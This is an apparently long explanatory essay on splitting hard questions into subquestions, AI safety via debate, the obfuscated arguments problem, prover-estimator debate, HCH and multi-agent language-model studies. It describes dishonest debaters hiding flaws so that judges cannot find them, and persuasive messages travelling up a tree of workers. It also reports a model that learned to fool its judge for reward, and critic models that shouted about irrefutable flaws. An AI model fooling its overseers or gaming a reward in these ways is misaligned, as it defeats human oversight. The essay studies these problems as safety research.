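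Belleri describes a philosopher called Erika who asks whether free will is compatible with determinism and at first takes free will to be the capacity to do otherwise. She later decides that "being the sole source of one's actions" fits people's intuitions better, and on that definition she answers "yes". A critic can say that she never answered her original question. A copy of Erika saved on the first day would confirm this, and under the rules of debate she would probably lose. But she changed her mind about a concept, which is a large part of what philosophers do, and did not try to deceive anyone. Belleri suggests that some inquiries can allow for such changes from the start, while others keep their meanings fixed. A decomposition tree could state at its root whether later answers may revise its terms.

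Ball goes further and denies that Erika must have changed the subject. In a dispute about same-sex marriage, an opponent may say that the purpose of marriage is to produce children. If the two sides meant different things by "marriage", this remark would have no bearing on what the other side calls marriage. Yet both sides treat it as an argument and reply to it. Ball concludes that they share a concept, and that the analysis people accept at the end of a debate can settle what the word meant all along. If that is right, a saved copy has no special authority over the meaning of its own words. Chalmers could reply that the two sides can have the same argument without the word, by disputing which couples the law should recognise and why.

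*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* (Knoll 2021) distinguishes disputes in which people talk past each other from disputes about questions with no single best answer, and either problem can occur without the other. Two people can talk past each other about whether a billion is a million, although the question has a definite answer in English. "Is the pope a bachelor?" has no single best answer, even if both people mean the same thing by "bachelor". The word can reasonably mean either an unmarried man or an unmarried man who is eligible to marry, and the pope fits only the first meaning. "Was Kant a bachelor?" gets a "yes" on both. This suggests checking a subquestion that contains an ambiguous word by answering it once for each reasonable meaning, since the ambiguity does no harm if all the answers agree.

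Chalmers's test stops working at the most basic concepts. Suppose a follower of Kant and a consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, disagree about whether an action is right. They can label their two standards right₁ and right₂ and agree about which actions meet each. They still disagree about which standard people ought to follow, but "ought" means nearly the same as "right". If they ban it too, they can no longer state their disagreement. Chalmers thinks they have a real dispute about a concept too basic for other words to explain, and says the same about some disputes over which animals are conscious. But the parties to a purely verbal dispute also can't state a disagreement once they give up the word, so the test can't distinguish the two cases. Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument against people who deny that any concepts are basic in this way.

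A commenter on the 2019 experiments raised a practical version of this difficulty. People stopped arguing about whether viruses are alive once they understood the complications and no longer needed a yes-or-no answer. But someone who has to choose between two actions still has to choose, even after deciding that "right" is too vague.

The daughter with the orchard is in that position. Suppose harm₁ means making someone's experience worse, and harm₂ means defeating something a person wanted, even if they never find out or are no longer alive. The slandered man suffers harm₂ but not harm₁, and so does the father if she sells. Two people who disagree about the sale could accept all of this. A tree that used harm₁ to reach the conclusion that she may sell because her father is not harmed would answer a different question. To answer the original one, it would also need a subquestion about whether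 harm₂ to a dead man gives her a reason not to sell. The two people would disagree about that, and defining "harm" further would not settle it.

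## Can an argument fail although every step that is checked looks right?

An argument can fail because it is long, even if everyone agrees on what its words mean. Suppose it needs all its steps, and each step is right with probability 0.99, independently of the others. With 10 steps, the whole argument is right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. With 100 steps, the probability falls to about 0.37. For a 100-step argument to be right with probability 0.90, each step would have to be right with probability of about 0.999.

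A judge who can't read all 100 steps of an argument might check a random sample. If exactly one of *n* steps is wrong, a sample of *k* steps contains it with probability *k*/*n*. For a 90% chance of finding the flaw, she has to check 90 steps out of 100, or 900 out of 1,000. A small sample gives her only weak evidence that the argument has no flaw. If she starts out thinking that a 100-step argument is equally likely to contain one flaw or none, and she checks 20 steps and finds nothing wrong, she should still think there is a 44% chance of a flaw.

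Sampling works much better when an argument has many flaws. If one step in ten is wrong, 22 random checks have a 90% chance of finding a wrong one, however long the argument is. A small sample is therefore enough when only widespread error could overturn the conclusion.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate was meant to do better than sampling because an opponent tells the judge where to look. In the prime-counting debate, Bob could trace Alice's error to a single number because he could count the primes in each half himself. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that this can fail because both debaters may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

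Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime, but finding its two factors would take an ordinary computer impossibly long. The honest debater says the number has factors, and offers the result of a quick test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it has none, splits the possible factors into a lower and a higher range, and claims that neither range contains one.

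Both debaters know that at least one of those two claims is false. But if the honest debater could always tell which one, she could factor the number. If she guesses, the dishonest debater divides the chosen range again, and she has to guess again. She needs about 1,000 correct guesses in a row to reach the factor. If she gets any of them wrong, the debate ends at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge finds that the dishonest debater was right about it.

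The dishonest debater can also say that a step in the honest argument must be wrong but that he can't tell which, so the judge hears the same complaint from both sides. Any step she checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost any step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano don't believe that this example would defeat debate. A proof about a test looks very different from a search through an astronomical range of numbers, and the honest debater could explain to the judge that a mistake in the proof would be far easier to find than a factor. If people look for a mistake and find none, that is some evidence that the proof is correct. Other cases are less clear, and mathematicians have sometimes believed wrong proofs for years.

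The cases from the physics debates were less clear-cut. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, every problem they had studied allowed a dishonest argument of this kind, including the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no way to find the flaw except by checking every claim in the tree. Cross-examination did not solve the problem, because a debater can answer every question consistently and still have a mistake somewhere.

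The honest arguments were also long. Two of them already had around 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. At the bottom of the tree, the two sides barely disagreed. The widest gap was on a claim that one debater considered almost 100% likely and the other 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

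These observations come from one small team's own debates. When a commenter asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts, the team replied that it had not tried this systematically. So nobody knows how often other experts would find the flaws.

### Small doubts that multiply

The gap between 96% and almost 100% matters because the argument has so many steps. If each of 100 independent steps is 99.99% likely to be right, the whole argument is 99% likely to be right. At 98% per step, it is only 13% likely. But if the true figure for a step is 98%, the dishonest debater says 99.99%, and the judge prefers whoever was closer to how the step turned out, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100.

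Barnes and Christiano therefore scored probabilities with a rule that heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so that the accurate debater does better on average. This works over many rounds of training, but in a single debate the overconfident debater will usually look right.

The steps may also depend on each other. In the RSA example, the honest debater might think each range has a 50% chance of being free of factors. Multiplying these gives a 25% chance that both are free of factors, although she knows the chance is zero. The team's rules therefore required debaters to judge each claim assuming that the opponent's earlier claims are true. She can then assign 50% to the first range and 0% to the second.

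None of these rules shows the judge where the flaw is. A safe alternative is for both debaters to write out their entire arguments in steps the judge can follow, so that each can search the other's for mistakes. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Debaters limited to polynomial time can then reach only the complexity class MA, which contains problems whose answers have a short written proof that a judge can check using random numbers. The original hope was to reach PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination.

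A calculation along the lines of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) shows why it matters whether a debater can locate the error. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to follow each one. Writing everything out takes a million steps. If the opponent can point to the one faulty step, the debaters write out only that one, for a total of 2,000. But if neither debater knows which step is wrong, the opponent has to ask for all of them to be written out, which again takes a million steps.

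The same post suggests letting the opponent set a similar problem with a known solution. In the RSA example, the honest debater could choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask the dishonest debater to find a factor of the product. If he can't, his assurance that RSA-2048 has no factor in some range gives no reason to believe it. This method requires a way to create hard problems with known answers, and the post discusses cases where it fails.

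### Letting the opponent say "I don't know where"

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed another answer in 2025, in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits it into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, not find the mistake. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the end, a person judges the last claim directly.

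Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, his estimate there is off by about one point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she earns almost nothing. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to choose one of the ten and would usually have lost.

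Bob can't simply doubt everything, because in each round Alice can also earn points if his new probabilities don't fit the one he gave before. For example, if he called a claim unlikely but then rates all the subclaims that establish it as nearly certain, she can predict the direction of his error and earn points. The points at stake grow each round, so Alice gains more when Bob is finally caught being inconsistent than she lost in earlier rounds.

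The paper proves two results about this game:

- An honest Alice who can answer all the subclaims in her own argument earns at least a fixed amount on average, whatever Bob does, provided that the argument is stable.
- For any strategy Alice might use, Bob has a reply that holds her average payoff to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. This is true even if her argument is unstable.

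Together, these results mean that Alice loses on average over many questions if she answers wrongly, but they do not guarantee that the judge is right in a given debate. The second result shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but not how to find it, since the procedure used in the proof would require the true answers. The amount of computation Bob needs in the proof also includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of subclaims per level. This factor is about a billion when *q* is ten.

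### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is stable if small errors about its parts can't have a large effect on its conclusion. The paper measures this with a number ρ (rho). If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. This definition corrects the one in the paper's first version, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and repaired the error, and they joined the paper as co-authors in the version dated July 2026.

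The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug find that it works. If two-thirds of the studies find this, critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies, or one-sixth of all studies, before the majority disappeared. For this claim ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim about the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

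For an argument with 100 necessary steps, the same definition gives a ρ of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two errors ever occur together, the argument is certain to contain one. (Independent errors sometimes coincide, which is why the earlier figure was a 63% chance of failure.)

A large ρ also makes training slow. With *d* levels of splitting, developers need on the order of ρᵈ debates before they can use the rewards to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. Five levels take about 1,000 debates if ρ is 4, and 100,000 if ρ is 10. If every level has ten subclaims and all of them are necessary, ρ is 10, and the method needs about as many debates as choosing branches at random would.

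The most important objection is that honest arguments can be unstable. Alice may know the right answer and be able to defend every step, but if all the arguments she can find are unstable, Bob can defeat her by doubting each step a little. The paper acknowledges that the protocol rejects such arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Rejecting both is the safer mistake, but it doesn't solve Barnes and Christiano's problem, which was how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones.

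How serious this drawback is depends on how often a stable argument is available. Alice needs only one, and in the paper's programming example she can supply many tests instead of proving that every line of her code is correct. Each test leaves Bob with some doubt, but together they make it likely that the code works. No comparable survey exists for arguments in general, and the paper lists as an open question which problems have stable arguments.

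### Tests with trained models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover and estimator on multiple-choice questions about long passages, much like the SAT questions in Mosaic. Two stronger models judged the final claims. The training did not work. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. In one transcript, the prover's subclaims were barely related to the claim above them, and the estimator gave everything a probability near 50% although it had the whole passage.

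Guan and Hou see a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn from those rewards, and argue that the failure isn't just a matter of scale. But they list the size of their models as a limitation. The models had one to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. They also kept the trees shallow and never planted hidden flaws, so the experiment did not test the protocol against obfuscation. They do not think the result refutes the theory.

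A simpler form of debate has had more success. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which one model solved competition mathematics problems, a second criticised each solution, and a third judged it. When the first model trained with the judge alone, it learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose higher and then levelled off. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy reached with the judge alone and the best reached by training on the correct answers.

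The critics pointed out real mistakes, but they also wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. This insistence is a cruder version of the complaint that a flaw must exist somewhere. The team had to limit the length of the criticisms because accuracy collapsed in early runs without a limit. The judge saw each solution whole, not split into subclaims, so these experiments don't test the obfuscated arguments problem either.

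### Seventeen million lines without a sample

Mathematicians can avoid this problem by having a computer check every step. Lean is a programming language for proofs, in which a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he found with the company's model Claude, is about 17 million lines long.

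A spot check could not have established that this proof is correct, because even if each line had only a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, independently of the others, the chance of no errors would be about one in 24 million. The Lean kernel instead checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it accepted all 175,187 files and that a second, independently written kernel also found no errors. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the second kernel checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes. Rubinstein also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines, posted on 25 November. This version is easier to study because it is over 200 times shorter, but it is no more certain.

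Length hardly matters here because the risk of error no longer grows with each step. It lies mostly in the checker, which is the same for every step, and in the statement at the top. The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

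1. The Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people found.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. Several different checkers accept the proof. Two of these come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

Programs did most of this work, but the first item needed experts in Lean and number theory, who read the statement and decided that it was the right one. The statement is short, and it was in the library before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

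People could know that the proof was correct without understanding it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that future debates might use Lean proofs for the mathematical subclaims and probabilities for the rest.

### Short arguments with doubtful premises

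Philosophical arguments don't fit neatly into either group. Many have the structure of a proof, in that every step is necessary, but their premises are no firmer than ordinary evidence, and often less firm. Here is one about the orchard:

1. Something can be bad for a person who never finds out about it.
2. If so, something can also be bad for a person who has died.
3. If so, selling the orchard would be bad for the father.
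4. If so, the daughter ought not to sell it.

Lean could immediately confirm that the conclusion follows from these four premises, and would then list the premises as assumptions. Rubinstein's check of the Riemann proof found only the three standard axioms that ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on, whereas the list for the orchard argument would contain nearly everything people disagree about.

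All four premises of this argument are stated, and a judge can read them in a minute. Many readers would pick out the second as the weakest, but it is hard to decide how weak it is. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the argument has a 41% chance of succeeding. At 90% each, the chance is 66%. Judges who differ by ten points on each premise can therefore disagree about whether the argument is more likely to succeed or fail, and Ought's judges often differed by more than ten points about film reviews.

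By the paper's measure, this argument is as stable as the claim about the drug, since four necessary premises also give a ρ of 4. The two differ in the size of their errors. If each part has a 1% chance of error, the conclusion is wrong at most 4% of the time. At 20%, that limit rises to 80%, so a protocol that tolerates small errors gives almost no guarantee.

Philosophy has at least one famous argument with a great many steps that all look right. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so after 9,999 removals a single grain is still a heap. The conclusion is obviously false, but philosophers have discussed the argument for more than two thousand years without agreeing on where it goes wrong. An estimator could give each removal a tiny chance of being the faulty step and reject the conclusion without identifying which one is faulty,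 though some philosophers would deny that any single step is.

An argument of the same length and form can also be sound. Removing one grain from a pile never makes the pile heavier, so a single grain weighs no more than ten thousand. Someone who checked only a sample of the removals could not distinguish these two arguments. People trust the argument about weight because they understand why removing a grain never adds weight, which gives them a much shorter argument.

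A philosopher can make a conclusion more stable by giving several reasons for it, each sufficient on its own. If three such reasons are independent and each has a 60% chance of being good, the chance that at least one is good is 94%. But suppose the three reasons against selling are that the father still has a claim on his daughter, that selling would be disloyal to him, and that she owes him gratitude. All three assume that she can still owe something to a man who no longer exists. If that assumption is false, all three fail, so the chance that at least one is good may be little more than 60%.

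## Is there reasoning that cannot be split at all?

Most of the difficulties so far appeared after somebody had split a question. In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that people are bad at finding a good split in the first place, and that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows this. He called his post an uncharitable rant that conveyed his intuitions, not his considered view, and he endorsed a commenter's criticism that such rants are one-sided and probably somewhat mistaken. He argued the point more carefully in his replies to comments.

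### Why companies split problems badly

Wentworth thinks HCH resembles a bureaucracy with endless layers. Real bureaucracies work badly even though most of the people in them are decent and want to help. He thinks this is mainly because good places to divide a problem are rare. A production line works because someone has already found good places to divide the work. Finding new ones is hard, and anyone who could do it reliably would make a lot of money.

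One of Wentworth's examples is a business owner who needs a contract. The owner doesn't know the law and has to rely on a lawyer who doesn't know what the business needs. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two of them together, even though people have had centuries, and plenty of financial reasons, to close that gap. A commenter who had designed hardware in teams said the members had to keep explaining things to one another until they all understood much the same things, because the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm. The commenter thought that replacing ten such people with a hundred who each had a tenth of the time would have wrecked the project.

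Wentworth took Relay as confirmation. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and players kept repeating work, until eventually one person would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth said he thought turns lasted five minutes but wasn't sure; they lasted ten. The account also doesn't fit every result, since the players who solved Prize Strings built on one another's work.

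Wentworth accepts that many problems split well, but he thinks a method for answering hard questions in general fails if even one subquestion comes up that people can't split without missing something crucial. This requirement is too strong. Every tree ends in questions that somebody answers whole, so an unsplittable subquestion causes trouble only if it is too big for one worker. Even then, the worker could report that she can't answer it, and the people above her would know which part is missing.

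A bad split does harm when the worker doesn't notice it. One commenter thought that a careful team with unlimited copies could guard against this by devoting more than 99% of its effort to checking, with many groups trying different approaches and criticising one another. Wentworth replied that nobody can tell by watching such a system whether it has overlooked something, unless they already know what it should have found. This is a serious problem for philosophical questions, which have no answer key to reveal an omission. A philosopher working alone can't tell what she has overlooked either. Wentworth concedes this, but says that people have to rely on their own reasoning, while relying on a tree is optional.

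### Would copies of one person do better?

Wei Dai replied that HCH differs from a company in two ways. A company's employees have different interests, while HCH consists of copies of one person. Employees are also expensive, while the idealised HCH tree has unlimited free labour and can include any number of coordinators. Economists' theories of organisational inefficiency assume that the participants want different things. Dai argued that if they all wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiency in those theories would disappear.

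Wentworth answered that people with a common goal still have to work out how much each contribution was worth. He had worked at startups of about 20 people that had plenty of coordination problems even though hardly anyone tried to claim undeserved credit. Another commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the pandemic. The housemates often spent hours each week negotiating what each of them could do, until they put a price on risk. Each of them could then do anything, but paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Each person could tell from the price how much a risk mattered to the others, which they had previously worked out slowly by negotiating. They didn't need the price to prevent cheating, because they trusted one another to report honestly.

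Dai agreed that prices carry information but pointed out that rival interests make matters worse, because everyone then has a reason to misstate the price. Dai also noted that working out such costs takes a lot of labour, which matters less if labour is free. (Dai was sceptical of HCH too, but thought Wentworth was too confident.)

Wentworth's other answer was that persuasive but wrong messages could spread up the tree. Suppose a worker near the bottom ignores her question and instead writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with a gripping argument for it. If every reader finds the message worth passing on, it reaches the top whether or not it is true, and nobody has to mean any harm. In a tree with ten subquestions per question and six layers below the root, a million workers answer the questions at the bottom. If one in 10,000 writes such a message, there are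 100 of them. If each reader accepts a message with probability 0.1, it has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past six readers. If that probability is 0.9, the chance is 53%. A larger tree is more likely to contain a message that persuasive.

How serious this is depends on what workers may send upwards. In Ought's experiment on film reviews, the judges of each subclaim sent up only a probability, so they could not pass on a gripping argument. A worker in the orchard tree who needs to know the reason behind a "yes" about the slandered man is more exposed to such arguments. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic about a group that could run experiments, but experiments settle few philosophical questions.

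Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had expected Relay to go badly but still thought that copies of a model could do well. Before anyone had played, he predicted that one of the puzzles would take more than 50 times as long in ten-minute turns as it would take him alone. That would have meant more than 250 hours, or 1,500 turns, whereas all 40 problems together got 281 turns. He argued that people who design a procedure for copies of one model have to work it out only once, whereas every human worker has to learn it separately. Wentworth accepted this, and said that if so much depends on a good procedure, testing one on people should be a high priority. Shah also pointed out that 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which might have strategies that no human organisation has. Wentworth was unconvinced, because bureaucracies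 seem to get worse as they grow.

Defenders of factored cognition have also said that they never expected a small group of people, without large trees or other aids, to solve the hardest exercises in an unfamiliar textbook. They think Ought didn't expect it either, and chose tasks where success would have meant a lot even though failure wouldn't have refuted the idea. This is a fair reply to Wentworth's use of Relay. It also leaves little evidence for or against the hypothesis, since people learn little from an experiment that fails when most of them expected it to.

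### What copies of a language model lose

Teams of language models allow a partial test of Dai's reply, because copies of one model working on the same task have no obvious rival interests. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared a single model with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. The single model and each team could use the same total number of reasoning tokens. Across three model families, the single model did as well as the teams or better, unless its ability to use the text it was given had been impaired.

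The gap was small. *PACE* (2026) breaks these results down by budget. At 100 tokens, copies that debated were 7.7 percentage points ahead of a single model, but both ran out of space in the middle of their reasoning. The single model was 1.2 points ahead at 500 tokens and 2.3 to 3.5 points ahead between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens. This comparison is also stricter than the one Dai had in mind, since a tree with free labour doesn't have to match a single model's budget.

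Teams can lose much more when every step depends on the one before. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites results from PlanCraft, a strictly sequential planning test on which every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single model. The paper gives the example of fixing a bug in a program, which requires interpreting the failing test, finding the cause and then writing the correction. Splitting this work among three workers only adds overhead, unless one of them contributes an observation or ability that the others lack. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) similarly distinguishes tests that a model can answer in one go, where larger teams have done better, from tasks that require sustained interaction, where coordination overhead and spreading errors dominate.

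WideSearch, a test in which models collect facts into a table, is at the other extreme. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) divided each table into three parts, for example by time period, and gave each part to a different worker. The workers did not communicate, and a program joined their parts. This works because a row usually doesn't depend on anything in the other parts.

Between these extremes, a lot depends on who chooses the split. Anchan and Sen describe a task where a model must follow several investors' transactions through long tables of prices. GPT-5 scored 57.0 when it attempted the whole task several times and took the most common answer. With an expert's split, in which separate workers extracted and calculated the figures for each investor, it scored 96.5 for about 16% more money. Automated systems that chose their own split gained at most 6.6 points and cost two to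 five times as much. Many of them had several copies attempt the whole task instead of really splitting it. Since a good split existed, the automated systems failed on this task because of bad technique. The result also supports Wentworth's claim that finding the split is the hard part. A good split wasn't enough for a weaker model, though, which improved only from 26.1 to 36.1.

### What a single thinker carries forward

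Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, argued in 2021 that a person who thinks for a long time also works by subproblems. His example was someone multiplying 12 by 17 in her head, who usually works out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17, then adds 170 and 34 to get 204. Similarly, someone choosing a present asks what the friend's hobbies are, then perhaps what the friend has complained about. Harth therefore compared two people who both split their problem. One has an hour and can send questions down an HCH tree. The other thinks alone for a hundred years and carries what she learns from each subproblem into the next.

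The person with an hour can go back and forth between asking and answering only a few times. In Harth's rough model, each answer improves a person's understanding in proportion to what they already understand, so *t* questions multiply it by (1 + *c*)ᵗ. If each answer adds 10% (*c* = 0.1), twenty questions multiply understanding by 6.7. If the solitary thinker gains only a thousandth as much from each question, or 0.01%, she needs about 19,000 questions to reach the same point, but 100,000 questions multiply her understanding by about 22,000.

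Under the model's assumptions, good questions depend on earlier answers. Harth's first posts for the series answered two subquestions, and Harth discovered they were the wrong ones only by answering them. A worker could ask the tree which question to ask next. But Harth thinks finding the right question is about as hard as solving the problem, and later in the work the request would have to include everything found so far.

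Workers can also communicate only through text. A thousand hours of work reach the person above as one message, which isn't enough to teach her a skill that takes many examples. If the workers below find something more important than what she asked about, they may leave it out. One of the central ideas in Harth's series began as a footnote, as Harth remembers it. Liu's chains of models lost the most when each model had to write its note from a single life, which fits this account.

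Harth tentatively concluded that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent, but argued from the limits on each worker and did not identify any problem that cannot be split. Christiano's preferred version of HCH relaxes those limits by letting a worker question the same copy repeatedly and refer others to a copy that knows something relevant. Harth thought this would restore some missing context but otherwise help little. Harth also gave an 85% chance that Ought would not get people with at most 30 minutes each to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they didn't know. Ought had already ended its factored evaluation experiments, so this prediction was never properly tested.

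Harth was more hopeful about debate, because the debaters already understand the problem when they choose how to split it. In one of Harth's examples, a proof in linear algebra contains the step λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. A judge who remembers school algebra can check this without knowing what λ stands for or what the proof is about. Harth gave an ideal form of debate perhaps a 60% chance of working.

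### Grounds that experts cannot write down

Some of what people learn over a long time is never put into an argument. Barnes and Christiano distinguish broadly between knowing something by reasoning step by step and knowing it by learning from many examples. They think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write out an argument for that confidence in which a layperson could check every step. An expert can make a much shorter argument using her own concepts, which she may trust from experience rather than because she has derived them from anything simpler. In a debate, she has to justify each of these concepts to the judge or argue without it.

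A simple case comes from the 2019 physics experiments, in which Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the odd behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs that can walk down stairs. Videos showed what happens, but nobody on the team could easily find a compelling explanation of why. The team decided to avoid such questions because it didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only evidence for an answer is having seen it happen.

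Spelling out an expert's unstated grounds step by step can take a lot of work, but in subjects where outcomes eventually become known, a judge can use the expert's track record to check the conclusion instead. Suppose an experienced nurse says that a baby is seriously ill but can't say how she knows. If the hospital finds that she was right in 180 of her last 200 such warnings, it has good reason to be about 90% confident in the next one, even though nobody has split her judgment into steps. Barnes and Christiano suggest something similar for AI systems. If an argument is too large to verify, they propose research into when people can trust what a model has learned from its data.

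A philosopher's sense that an argument must be wrong may also come from long experience with similar arguments. But if she finds it obvious that something can harm a person who never feels it, and can't say why, nobody can look up how often she has been right about such things. Until someone finds an argument for her view, a judge has nothing to check. Of the cases where experts can't state their grounds, this comes closest to reasoning that cannot be split, but a judge who heard the whole case would have the same problem.

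### True parts in a misleading argument

A split can also mislead even when every part is true. In an old riddle, three guests pay $10 each for a hotel room. The clerk realises that the room costs only $25 and sends a porter up with $5. The porter keeps $2 and gives each guest $1. Each guest has now paid $9, which makes $27, and the porter has $2, which makes $29. Where is the missing dollar? All the figures are right, but the porter's $2 is already part of the $27, so adding them counts the $2 twice.

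Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest debaters break a physics problem down in the wrong way and then make claims that were true but, within that framework, led to the wrong answer. Debates went worse when the dishonest side presented a compelling case and the honest side could only attack it, which was one reason for the rule that both debaters argue and object at the same time. But the rule doesn't help an honest debater who has to choose one claim to challenge when every claim is true.

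Barnes and Christiano describe a solution called meta-debate. Each argument includes one further question: given the subquestions and answers in this round, which answer to the main question is better? In the hotel riddle, the honest debater would accept the $27 and the $2, and challenge only the claim that together they show a dollar is missing. The next round would be about that claim. She could then point out that the guests' $27 consists of $25 for the room and $2 for the porter, which a judge can easily check.

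Better rules can therefore deal with misleading frameworks of this kind. Such a rule would also have let Ought's second expert object to the argument about the film banned in China. However, whoever judges the extra question in a meta-debate needs to see all the claims in the round together, so that worker can't work without context.

In philosophy, people often disagree about the framework itself. Someone who thinks the daughter may sell the orchard could list what each person would experience. The daughter would be relieved, her brothers would enjoy their share of the money, and her father would feel nothing. All of this may be true, but an opponent could use the meta-debate to object that experiences are not all that matters. The judge would then have to decide whether anything else matters, which is close to deciding the whole question. Meta-debate makes this disagreement explicit but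 may not make it easier for the judge to settle.

### Beliefs that have to be weighed together

Some judgments seem to depend on everything else a person believes. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that experience tests beliefs together, not one at a time. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, so astronomers supposed there was another planet, but nobody found one. In 1915 Einstein explained the orbit with a new theory of gravity. The same kind of failed prediction led people to revise their list of planets in one case and the law of gravity in the other.

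A worker can still test one belief if her question states the others. For example, the question "If Newton's law holds and there are no other planets, where should Uranus be tonight?" has a definite answer. But if Uranus is somewhere else, she can't tell from her question alone which assumption to give up, because that depends on what else would have to change. Quine later wrote that in practice the relevant group of beliefs is never the whole of science, so one person may be able to consider the whole group at once.

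For one kind of problem, treewidth measures exactly how much the parts depend on each other. *An approach for systematic decomposition of complex llm tasks* (2025) describes a task as a set of variables with constraints between them, and arranges the variables in overlapping groups that form a tree. Workers can handle the groups separately, and their solutions combine into a solution of the whole as long as they agree on the variables they share. Treewidth is the size of the largest group, minus one, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. As treewidth rises, splitting helps less, so a problem can become unsplittable in practice by degrees. Suppose an organiser has to put each of 100 guests into one of two rooms. If each guest's place depends only on the next guest in a line, groups of two are enough, and each has four combinations to consider. If every guest's place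 depends on every other's, one group has to contain all 100 guests, with 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

Checking a finished seating plan is much easier, because a different worker can check each pair of guests, even if everyone's place depends on everyone else's.

John Rawls described moral reasoning as a similar kind of adjustment in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person begins with judgments about particular cases and with principles that might explain them. When the two conflict, she may revise either, and she goes back and forth until they fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. Any judgment or principle may have to change later, so a worker who has settled one can't treat it as final.

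Consider three beliefs about the orchard:

- Every duty is a duty to somebody who exists.
- The daughter has a duty to keep her promise.
- If she has that duty, it is a duty to her father and nobody else, and he no longer exists.

Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not. If someone has 20 moral beliefs, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to check for such conflicts. Contradictions that involve more beliefs take more work to find, but workers can still divide that work, and most of them don't need to know anything about the orchard.

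Deciding which belief to give up is harder to divide. If each belief had a fixed importance, different workers could estimate how much each one matters and someone could add up the estimates. But how much it matters to give up one belief depends on which others must go too. A person might accept an attractive principle if it only required her to give up the judgment that the slandered man was wronged. If it also required her to say that wills and deathbed promises count for nothing, she might reject it and keep all three judgments.

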